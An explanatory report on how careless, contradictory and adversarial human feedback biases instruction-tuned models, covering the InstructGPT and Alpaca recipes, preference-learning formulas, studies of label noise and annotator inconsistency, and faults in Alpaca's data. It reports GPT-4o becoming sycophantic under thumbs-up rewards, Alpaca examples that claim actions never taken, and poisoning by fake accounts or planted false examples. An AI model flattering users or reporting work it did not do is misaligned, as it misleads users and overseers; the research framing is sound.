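# How low-quality, contradictory and adversarial human feedback biases instruction-tuned language models

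## How does human feedback get into an instruction-tuned model?

An instruction-tuned language model is a language model trained to carry out requests. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, made the type famous. Alpaca, which a Stanford group released in March 2023, showed how cheaply a small team could build one. Each started from a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of general text and has had no further training. Base models write fluently but do not reliably answer requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's base model GPT-3, when given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, produced three more requests for stories.

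Developers close that gap with human feedback in the form of written answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and user reactions. Some of this feedback is careless, some contradicts the rest, and some comes from people who want to do damage. This report examines how such feedback affects the finished model, especially when it produces a bias, meaning a consistent tilt in the model's answers toward a trait, view or group that the task does not justify. The effect depends a good deal on where in training the feedback is used.

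### The ChatGPT recipe

OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as an earlier sibling model, InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. Only InstructGPT has a detailed public record, so it is the better example of how the training works.

After a screening test, OpenAI hired about 40 annotators (people who write, compare or rate answers for a developer) through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

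OpenAI's annotators first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers, going over the set sixteen times. This stage, called supervised tuning, treats whatever the annotator wrote as the target, including its tone, length and mistakes. Even a correct answer can be a poor target because, as OpenAI pointed out, the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while the written one reflects what the annotator knows.

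Next, OpenAI took about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers, had its models write four to nine answers to each, and asked an annotator to rank the answers. Each pair of answers in a ranking gives a preference label, which records that someone judged one answer better than the other for the same prompt. Four answers yield 6 labels and nine yield 36. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one annotator each, so one person's habit or temporary lapse could affect as many as 36 labels, with no second annotator's judgment to check them against.

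OpenAI used these labels to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model from the supervised stage answered another 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the answering model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human feedback entered the last stage only through the reward model, so any mistake it had learned from the rankings could affect answers that no person had read.

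Researchers and customers, as well as annotators, shaped InstructGPT, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers chose most of the prompts for the later stages, and they came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but reversed that order for the final evaluation. The researchers also instructed annotators to reward epistemic humility, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

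Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Human feedback on a few tens of thousands of prompts had improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger. Nothing in the method limits this influence to good judgments, so bad ones can also have a large effect.

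For ChatGPT, annotators instead wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. They then ranked alternative replies as before.

### From a label to a changed model

How does a click on "answer A is better" alter what a model writes? The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

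P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A beats B) is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B for the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are the two answers' scores. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so A should win three comparisons out of four. With equal scores, it would win half. Training a reward model reverses this calculation by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If annotators picked A in 75 comparisons out of 100, the fitted gap will be near 1.1. Adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted probabilities, since the formula uses only the gaps.

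Reinforcement learning then has to trade two things off. It should raise the reward, but it should not drag the model too far from where it started, because a model that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's flaws. InstructGPT's training therefore subtracted a penalty for drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out the ideal solution to this trade-off:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y))

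Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. In InstructGPT, the starting model is the one produced by supervised tuning, not the base model. The notation exp means e raised to the power in brackets. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities come from calculating the right-hand side for every possible answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The optimization pressure, k, sets how strongly training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers and away from its starting behaviour, with k = 0 leaving the model unchanged.

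Suppose the starting model gives the two answers from before, with their gap of 1.1, equally often. At k = 1, the trained model favours A by 3 to 1, just as the annotators did. At k = 4, it favours A by about 81 to 1. Real training only approximates the formula, but it can likewise turn a mild preference in the labels into a much stronger one in the model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. The trick is to solve the formula above for the reward. The reward of an answer turns out to be (1/k) times the logarithm of π/π₀, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into Bradley-Terry and the extra term cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is a quantity that developers can compute from the model itself:

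Loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) − log( π(l | x) / π₀(l | x) ) ] )

The loss is the number that training minimizes, log is the natural logarithm, w is the answer the annotator preferred and l is the one they rejected. The constant β is 1/k, so a small β means strong optimization pressure. Each step raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, and does so more strongly when the model currently ranks the pair the other way round. This is desirable when the label is right, but if the label is wrong and the model was right, the step pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction. DPO removes the reward model but keeps the preference labels and the Bradley-Terry assumption, so any flaws in the labels still affect the trained model.

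### The Alpaca recipe

Alpaca's makers hired no annotators. They started from 175 tasks, each an instruction with one worked example, that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had written with their labmates at the University of Washington for *Self-Instruct*. *Self-Instruct* uses a language model to expand such a seed set. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two from earlier rounds, and shows them to the model, which writes new ones. The model then writes inputs and answers for the new instructions. Automatic filters remove instructions that overlap too heavily with existing ones, that mention things like images or graphs, or that are too long or too short. The rest join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

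Wang and colleagues ran this on GPT-3 and got about 52,000 instructions. One of them checked a sample of 200 and found that only 54% were valid in every part. Many of the rest were partly right or at least in the correct format.

For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) kept the 175 seeds, simplified the procedure and replaced GPT-3 with a better OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which produced 52,000 instruction examples for less than $500. They then used supervised tuning to train LLaMA 7B, a Meta base model with seven billion parameters, on these examples, which took three hours on eight graphics processors. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning. Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

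Alpaca's direct human input was only 175 tasks from one university group, but it also absorbed other people's preferences indirectly, by imitating answers from text-davinci-003. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, using a reward model built on human graders' comparisons. Alpaca picked up at least one trait from those answers. Taori and colleagues note that its answers are typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003 wrote short ones. Alpaca could pick up a bias or an error the same way. The published recipe has no step at which a person reads the 52,000 answers before training, and later users of the data found many errors in it.

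The seeds have had a long life. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175 tasks and adds reinforcement learning from automated feedback on top.

### Users as a source

Once a product is running, its users generate far more feedback than any hired team. The simplest kind comes from a button, such as the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on these hearts. Meta built a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that relied on annotators. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. When hearts were given too much weight, the model also learned to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

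Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often as a friendly way to end a chat. Every other message is labelled zero, although most users who gave no heart presumably never formed an opinion of the message. Users also rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate ones. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out, saw little benefit, and relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

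OpenAI similarly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model became markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting its release. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

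Users also give feedback in their replies, and a written complaint carries more information than a click. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects. Their method shows the same model the objection as a hint and measures how the probability of each word in the original answer changes. Training then reinforces the words that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely. Training Qwen3-8B this way on 14,000 real conversations improved its results on every benchmark they ran. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from users' comments and conversation histories.

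Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got a more mixed result. Using the content of users' follow-ups helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, since the methods differ, but they are a reason not to assume that a detailed follow-up message is a reliable signal.

### What has changed since

InstructGPT and Alpaca are no longer current, but longer pipelines still use their training stages. Olmo 3, an open model family that Kleine Buening and colleagues used in their tests, includes one version from the end of supervised tuning and another from the end of DPO. OpenAI described much the same order in its 2025 practice, with supervised tuning on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models" followed by reinforcement learning on reward signals from many sources.

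The largest change is that developers now use AI judges, which are language models that compare or grade answers in place of a person, and rewards that a program can check. For example, a program can check whether a solution to a mathematics problem reaches the right result, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that outsiders do not know how the latest models balance human and AI preference data. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. This makes it hard to trace a bias in a current model back to its labels, and it explains why so much of the evidence comes from older or smaller systems.

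Human labels still matter where no program can check the answer, as with tact, tone or the usefulness of advice. Lambert says a typical small contract for human preference data costs around half a million dollars for six weeks of deliveries, which suggests that developers still need the data. Apart from giving preferences, he says, people now mainly write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. If an AI judge was itself trained on human preferences, those preferences still influence the model indirectly, as they did with Alpaca.

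### Four ways for feedback to go wrong

A single prompt is enough to show the differences: "What is the capital of Tanzania?" The answer is Dodoma, which replaced Dar es Salaam, the largest city, in 1974. (Alpaca got this wrong.)

An annotator who sees both names and knows the right one may still click the wrong button. This is a random error, a wrong label whose direction does not depend on what the answers contain. The slip would be just as likely on a question about cooking as on one about Tanzania.

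If most of the annotators believe, as many people do, that the largest city must be the capital, they will read carefully and still choose Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital. This is systematic error, in which labels are wrong in the same direction because annotators share a habit, a taste or a gap in knowledge. Hiring ten more people with the same belief only makes the wrong answer look better supported. Shared preferences can also cause systematic error. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to annotators' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive.

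Suppose instead that both answers are correct. One is "Dodoma", and the other adds a sentence about the move from Dar es Salaam. An annotator who wants a quick fact picks the short one, and another who values context picks the long one. This is disagreement rather than error. Annotators who judge carefully can still give different labels because they value different things or read the task differently. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, warns that a single feedback function may not be able to capture such variation, and a standard reward model is a single function. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of their conflicting labels were errors.

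Finally, someone who wants the model to name the wrong capital for Tanzania may open a few dozen accounts and give a thumbs-down to every reply that mentions Dodoma, or add instruction examples with the false answer to a public dataset. Both are adversarial feedback, which means examples or labels that someone supplies to make the model worse or to steer it. Placing them in training data is called poisoning.

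These faults do not always lead to bias, which here means a consistent flaw in a model's answers and includes more than prejudice against a group. Getting one capital wrong is just an error, but a model that regularly names the largest city when asked for a capital is biased. So is a model that pads every answer or sides with whatever the user seems to believe.

The training data seldom show which fault produced a given label. "Dar es Salaam beats Dodoma" is the same record whether it came from a slip, a misconception or an attack, and Bradley-Terry gives it the same weight. A three-to-one split among the labels produces a score gap of 1.1 whether the minority labels came from tired annotators, annotators with different tastes or saboteurs. Yet each case needs a different response. A second annotator will often catch a slip but may well share a misconception. Where people honestly disagree,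 no label is the correct one, and someone has to decide whose preference the model should follow. An attacker who knows about the checks can write feedback that passes them.

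## How common are wrong and inconsistent judgments, and where do they come from?

Researchers can't count wrong preference labels directly because most prompts have no answer key. They instead measure how often a label agrees with another one, such as a label from a different annotator, an expert, a model, or the same annotator on another day. The resulting estimates of how many labels are wrong run from about 1% to nearly 50%. Much of that range comes from the choice of comparison and has little to do with how careful the annotators were.

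### Agreement between people

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators is less impressive than it sounds, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. To turn it into an error rate, we have to assume something about why people disagree. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each annotator misses it with probability e, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

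agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Two annotators who each mislabel 16% of pairs independently will agree 73% of the time. They will also agree 73% of the time if they never make mistakes but the two answers are equally good in 54% of pairs, because they will agree on all the clear pairs and, choosing at random, on half of the rest. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore consistent with either a 16% error rate or no errors at all.

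A shared misconception, like the one about Tanzania's capital, increases agreement among annotators even though their judgments are wrong. OpenAI hired another group of annotators without giving them its screening test, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened group. This difference is unlikely to mean that skipping the test made them better judges.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for Anthropic's widely used "helpful and harmless" dataset, the company's researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. This is lower than OpenAI's 73%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI's measures agreement among annotators. If the researchers were always right, the annotators were wrong about 37% of the time.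 If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, the formula above puts that rate at about a quarter.

Both numbers may be unreliable. Bai and colleagues suspect that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward model also did worse on them than on the full test set. They also largely let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, which may explain some of the gap.

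Later work often cites a third figure, from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The paper states that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used to train language models are "noisy", meaning that they disagree with a ground truth such as an expert's judgment. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected ten results from other papers rather than measuring this themselves. Only one result concerns people, and it gives a range of 19% to 37% for crowd workers judging answers to MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. The other nine describe AI judges and reward models. The 20% to 40% range is therefore a reasonable summary of how often one judge disagrees with another, but weak evidence of how often human annotators are wrong.

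### Two estimates for one dataset

Two groups have used models to help estimate the share of unreliable labels in Anthropic's dataset. One group's estimate was just over 25% and the other's was 39%.

The lower estimate comes from *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which used eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench, a public test of such models. Each model scored both answers in every pair, and it agreed with the human label if it gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had chosen. For 7.1% of the labels, no model agreed with the annotator, and for another 18.7%, only one to three did. The estimate is the sum of these two figures, 25.8%. All eight models agreed with the annotator on 37% of the labels.

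Some of the labels that no model supported are hard to defend. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the annotator preferred an answer that suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that suggested a bed and some toys.

Still, a vote by reward models can't settle which human labels are wrong, because reward models themselves learn from preference data. Yeh and colleagues note that strong ones typically train on datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4. Eight models with similar training can share a bias, for example toward longer answers, and will then outvote an annotator who lacks it. The same disagreement can also count as a human error in one paper and a machine error in another, depending on which labels are treated as correct. In the figures that Gao and colleagues collected, AI judges have a noise rate of close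 to 30% on the same Anthropic dataset, apparently because the original researchers took the human labels as the truth. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), which had GPT-4 relabel entries in this dataset four times to find the ambiguous ones, runs into the same difficulty.

Yeh and colleagues also had three new annotators review 160 pairs, 40 from each level of model agreement. The annotators could pick a winner or answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained each choice. They agreed with the original label more often when more of the models had agreed with it, so the models' judgments did carry information about label quality.

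Among the labels that no model supported and that the new annotators also overturned, 64% were plain mistakes. Even if the new annotators had overturned every label that no model supported, plain mistakes among them would make up less than 5% of the dataset. Where the three annotators could not agree, mistakes accounted for only 2% of cases. Nearly all the rest arose because the request was a matter of taste or because annotators applied different criteria or thresholds. For instance, one user wanted more things to do in San Diego. One answer suggested Legoland and the zoo, the other suggested shopping and craft beer, and preferring either would not be a mistake.

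Other pairs contained two bad answers. When asked about the best time to rob a neighbour's house, for example, the model gave two replies that both helped with the planning. An annotator who must pick one produces a label that looks like any other but gives almost no information about what a good answer would be. Such pairs were especially common in the harmlessness half of the dataset, which may be why 39% of its labels had the support of three or fewer models, compared with 21% in the helpfulness half.

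The higher estimate comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier and flags the labels that the classifier confidently contradicts. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples in Anthropic's dataset, or 39%. Here is what the same tool flagged elsewhere:

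| Dataset | What it records | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, judged by people and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People's scores for helpfulness | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's scores for quality | 6.1% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | People's choices between two answers | 39.0% |
| SHP | Which of two Reddit comments got more votes | 47.8% |

The first three datasets contain scores for individual answers, while the last two contain comparisons. That difference is a better explanation than careless annotators for why the rate of flagged labels is ten times as high in Anthropic's data as in HelpSteer. Pan and colleagues' method treats answers one at a time, and 321,600 is about twice the 161,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues count in the Anthropic data. So Cleanlab probably processed each answer separately, with a label for whether it had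 won. But an answer can win because its rival was worse. The winning reply about the burglary is still terrible, and a classifier that rates it as terrible will flag its label as wrong, even though the label was correct as a comparison.

The 48% figure for SHP supports this reading, since a classifier that had learned nothing useful would contradict about half of the labels when half of all answers are winners.

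Cleanlab's method is also circular, because its classifier learns from the labels it is meant to check. The tool can therefore find labels that break a pattern, but it can't determine whether the pattern is correct. If most annotators prefer Dar es Salaam, the classifier will learn to predict it, and Cleanlab will flag the labels from the few people who correctly chose Dodoma.

The hand-checked cases suggest that clear mistakes make up a modest part of what the models flagged, and that most of the flagged pairs are ones where careful people disagree or neither answer deserved to win. Neither 25% nor 39% should therefore be read as an error rate.

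### Agreement with oneself

Different values can explain why two people disagree, but they are a less likely explanation when one person gives the same answer two very different scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used such cases to argue that many of the responses RLHF treats as preferences may not be preferences. They argue that developers should ask whether people had a judgment to give before asking how to combine their judgments.

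In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that survey respondents who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference only when asked for it, so describing the same outcome as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate leads to different choices.

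Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two datasets. In PRISM, people talk with language models and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of an annotator's score differences in both datasets. They found that 20% of 683 PRISM pairs and 36% of 673 PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

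Both figures are less reliable than they look. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had identical answers. In nearly all the others, the annotator had scored two different answers to the same prompt and may have had a good reason to prefer one. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. A check on a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gives 55%.

The PluriHarms figure has a different problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that four of those pairs differed in how harmful they were. For example, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and its partner asks for the same over several days with injuries. An annotator ought to rate these differently. About 106 of the 240 gaps counted as inconsistent went in the direction the researchers had marked as correct.

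The remaining three pairs give a cleaner test because each makes the same request in two wordings. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across all annotators, the average score fell from 80 to 65 between these two wordings, so phrasing causes systematic error as well as random error.

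For PRISM, the researchers narrowed the 136 pairs to the 44 in which one person had scored exactly the same answer from the same model to the same prompt, then sorted these by likely cause.

| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no real preference but has to enter a score | 25 | A standard friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
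| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The annotator cares about the issue and is still undecided | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The distinction is useful because each category should be handled differently. A score from an annotator who had no preference is best left out, but scores from one who weighed real considerations differently on two days still carry some information. Someone who picks A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but point out that the same three-to-one record could come from someone reacting to the wording.

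The percentages can't show how common non-attitudes are among ordinary ratings, because they come from only 44 cases, which the researchers chose for their inconsistent scores. In sorting the cases, the researchers also relied on their own sense of what a person could plausibly have a preference about. They classed all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a real preference about them. An annotator who wasn't paying attention would have left the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which is some evidence against inattention as the general explanation but doesn't rule it out in individual cases.

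Inconsistent scores probably overstate how often the same people would reverse a preference between two answers. An annotator in a generous mood might add 20 points to every score. Their scores would then look inconsistent with last week's, but they would still prefer the same answer in a side-by-side comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task.

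Their most important claim is that the inconsistency leans one way. To test it, they dropped the 15-point pairs and used a different measure on PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and looked at how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme / variance expected from an equally large random selection of that annotator's ratings

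A ratio near 1 means that the theme did not affect how much the person's ratings varied. Most annotators had ratios below 1, and no clear line separated good annotators from bad ones. Traits such as age, education and political views predicted very little. But annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

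If that is right, these annotators pull the group's ratings toward leniency, whereas random errors around a common average would leave that average unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation described in their appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. They do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

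However, the ratio may partly reflect how widely an annotator spreads their scores. Someone who scores every prompt about child safety near 100 will have a low ratio, while someone who gives a mild prompt 40 and a graphic one 95 will have a high ratio, although they may be reading more carefully. Strict annotators could therefore look consistent partly because their scores bunch together at the top of the scale. The correlation shows that the two groups judge differently, but it does not show that the lenient group is wrong, so flipping a verdict does not necessarily correct it.

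No one knows yet how this affects a finished model either. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train one, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Where the bad labels come from

Some wrong and inconsistent judgments result from how developers set up the work. Time pressure, for example, encourages snap judgments. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality work through Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task. But Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster, and they supplied about 80% of Anthropic's dataset.

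A few workers can also produce most of the data. Anthropic found that about 20 of its Mechanical Turk workers had produced some 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, which is enough for one person's habits to matter. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. It did not filter them by the quality of their labels.

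Unclear criteria are another cause of disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so checking whether annotators repeat their own judgments would not reveal the problem. A clearer instruction might prevent it. Forcing annotators to choose between two equally poor answers also adds labels that reflect little real preference. Anthropic reduced this problem somewhat by letting annotators say how strongly they preferred an answer and dropping the comparisons with the weakest preference.

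Annotators also can't reward accuracy they can't recognise. Anthropic told its annotators that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Checking a claim about tax law or a drug interaction takes far longer than the few seconds needed to open a link, and may require training the annotator does not have. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* likewise found that people's overall preference scores cover most of what matters in an answer fairly well but give too little weight to factual accuracy. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* also lists limited resources and cognitive biases as causes of unreliable feedback.

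Some feedback comes from AI rather than the annotator. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report from the news site 404 Media, covers annotators who work on OpenAI's models through outside firms. More than ten thousand people work on some of these projects, according to an internal document. Annotators may not use AI, and for those who review other annotators' work, the ban includes AI translation and the writing tool Grammarly. Two annotators told Cox that people had lost their jobs for breaking the rule, and one said this happened all the time. Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a firm that employed two of Cox's sources, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

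These accounts establish that the practice exists but not how common it is, since nobody outside the companies knows how many people use AI without getting caught. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work, and are instructed not to rely on automatic detectors.

When an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better, the dataset records the chatbot's preference as a human one. If many annotators consult the same few chatbots, they will also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the errors systematic. These labels could look unusually reliable in an audit like Yeh and colleagues', because the models used to check them may share the chatbots' preferences.

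Cox also spoke to an annotator who had worked for various AI companies and described either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer to sabotage the training. This anonymous account shows that the motive exists, but not how common it is, and the article does not say that OpenAI was among the companies. Always picking the worse answer does more damage than choosing at random, because random choices between two answers are still right about half the time, while consistently wrong ones cancel out a careful colleague's work. The annotator doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of others were rating prompts too. Those other ratings do limit the damage to the dataset as a whole, but where a developer assigns each comparison to a single annotator, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, there is no second rating of the same comparison to outvote a sabotaged one.

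One hypothesis is that tired or distressed annotators tend to err in the same direction, rather than making random slips that fall equally on either answer. A tired person might judge by whatever is easiest to see, such as which answer is longer or more confident. Someone who has spent hours reading violent material, which Anthropic warned its annotators they might find upsetting, might become either quicker to call things harmful or harder to shock. If errors do lean one way, collecting more labels from equally exhausted people would reinforce them instead of averaging them out. Testing this hypothesis would require recording, with each label, how long the annotator had been working and what they had just read.

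## What do faulty instruction examples do to Alpaca-style models?

A terrible answer can still teach a model something useful in a comparison if it is ranked below a better one. Supervised tuning includes no such comparison, so the model learns to reproduce the terrible answer.

Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, write the goal as making the teacher's answers as probable as possible, where the teacher is the model that wrote them. This is the same as minimizing a loss:

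Loss = −log π(y | x)

As before, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to instruction x, but y is now the answer in the dataset. The formula does not depend on whether y is true.

One of Alpaca's instruction examples converts 25 metres to "25km". Suppose a model already gives the right answer, 0.025 km, a probability of 90%, and gives "25km" 2%. The faulty example then has a loss of 3.9, while a correct one would have a loss of 0.1 and barely change the model. The higher the probability a model already gives the right answer, the more the faulty example shifts it away from that answer.

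A single example rarely determines the model's answer, though. Over many similar instructions, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the dataset. If the wrong answers all differ, each is rare and the right answer can still be the most likely, but a wrong answer that keeps recurring can become more likely than the right one.

### What was wrong with Alpaca's data

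Volunteers who set out to repair Alpaca's 52,000 examples listed the faults they found in the *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*. These cases come from the card:

| Fault | Instruction | Answer in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Summarize a BBC article, given only its web address | A paragraph about protests in Belarus |
| Merged instructions | Should I invest in stocks? | General advice, then an unrelated exercise on finding the noun in a sentence |
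| Empty output | Find the area of a rectangle 4 cm by 5 cm | Nothing |
| Wrong answer | Find the median of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 | 5 (it is 4.5) |
| Impossible request | Increase the font size to 12 points | A statement that the font size is now 12 points |

Text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's training examples, could not open web pages or change fonts. A model that imitates these answers learns to summarize articles it hasn't read and to report actions it hasn't taken. The merged example probably came from a program that failed to split a batch of output. Text-davinci-003 wrote twenty instructions at a time, and the stray exercise still carries the number 18.

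The volunteers estimate in the card that about 80% of the maths problems had wrong answers, but they don't explain how they arrived at that figure. In a more careful but much smaller check, *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 Alpaca examples that the volunteers had changed or dropped with similar ones from the cleaned set. Three of the researchers had to agree, after discussion, that one of the two was clearly worse. They confirmed 146 faulty examples, of which 77 contained only noise, such as a stray "no input" in the text, and 14 had errors of fact or arithmetic.

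The researchers also tested whether a program could find the faults. They trained small language models on the data and ranked the examples by how probable the models had found each answer during training, on the theory that errors are harder to predict. On Alpaca's data, the best version scored 55% for average precision, a measure of how well a ranking puts faulty examples first, against 45% for a random order. On a different dataset, with artificial errors that the researchers had inserted, the same method scored 84% against 50% for a random order. Real faults are harder to spot, probably because a wrong median reads as fluently as a right one, and a "no input" that appears hundreds of times becomes easy to predict.

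A modest number of such faults made little difference in a preliminary experiment by Weber-Genzel and colleagues. They trained one model on about 7,000 examples, 8% of them faulty, and another on the same set with the faults corrected. On new tasks, the first model scored 35.7% for overlap with reference answers and the second scored 35.9%. The first model also correctly answered some questions that it had been trained on wrong answers to.

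A published model called T0 did much worse on one template in its training data, which asked whether two questions mean the same thing. A processing error had left the answer blank in every example, and when the researchers used that template, T0 always returned a blank. In the training loss, correct answers to similar instructions counteract scattered faults, but nothing counteracted this blank, which always followed the same wording.

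### Did removing the bad examples help?

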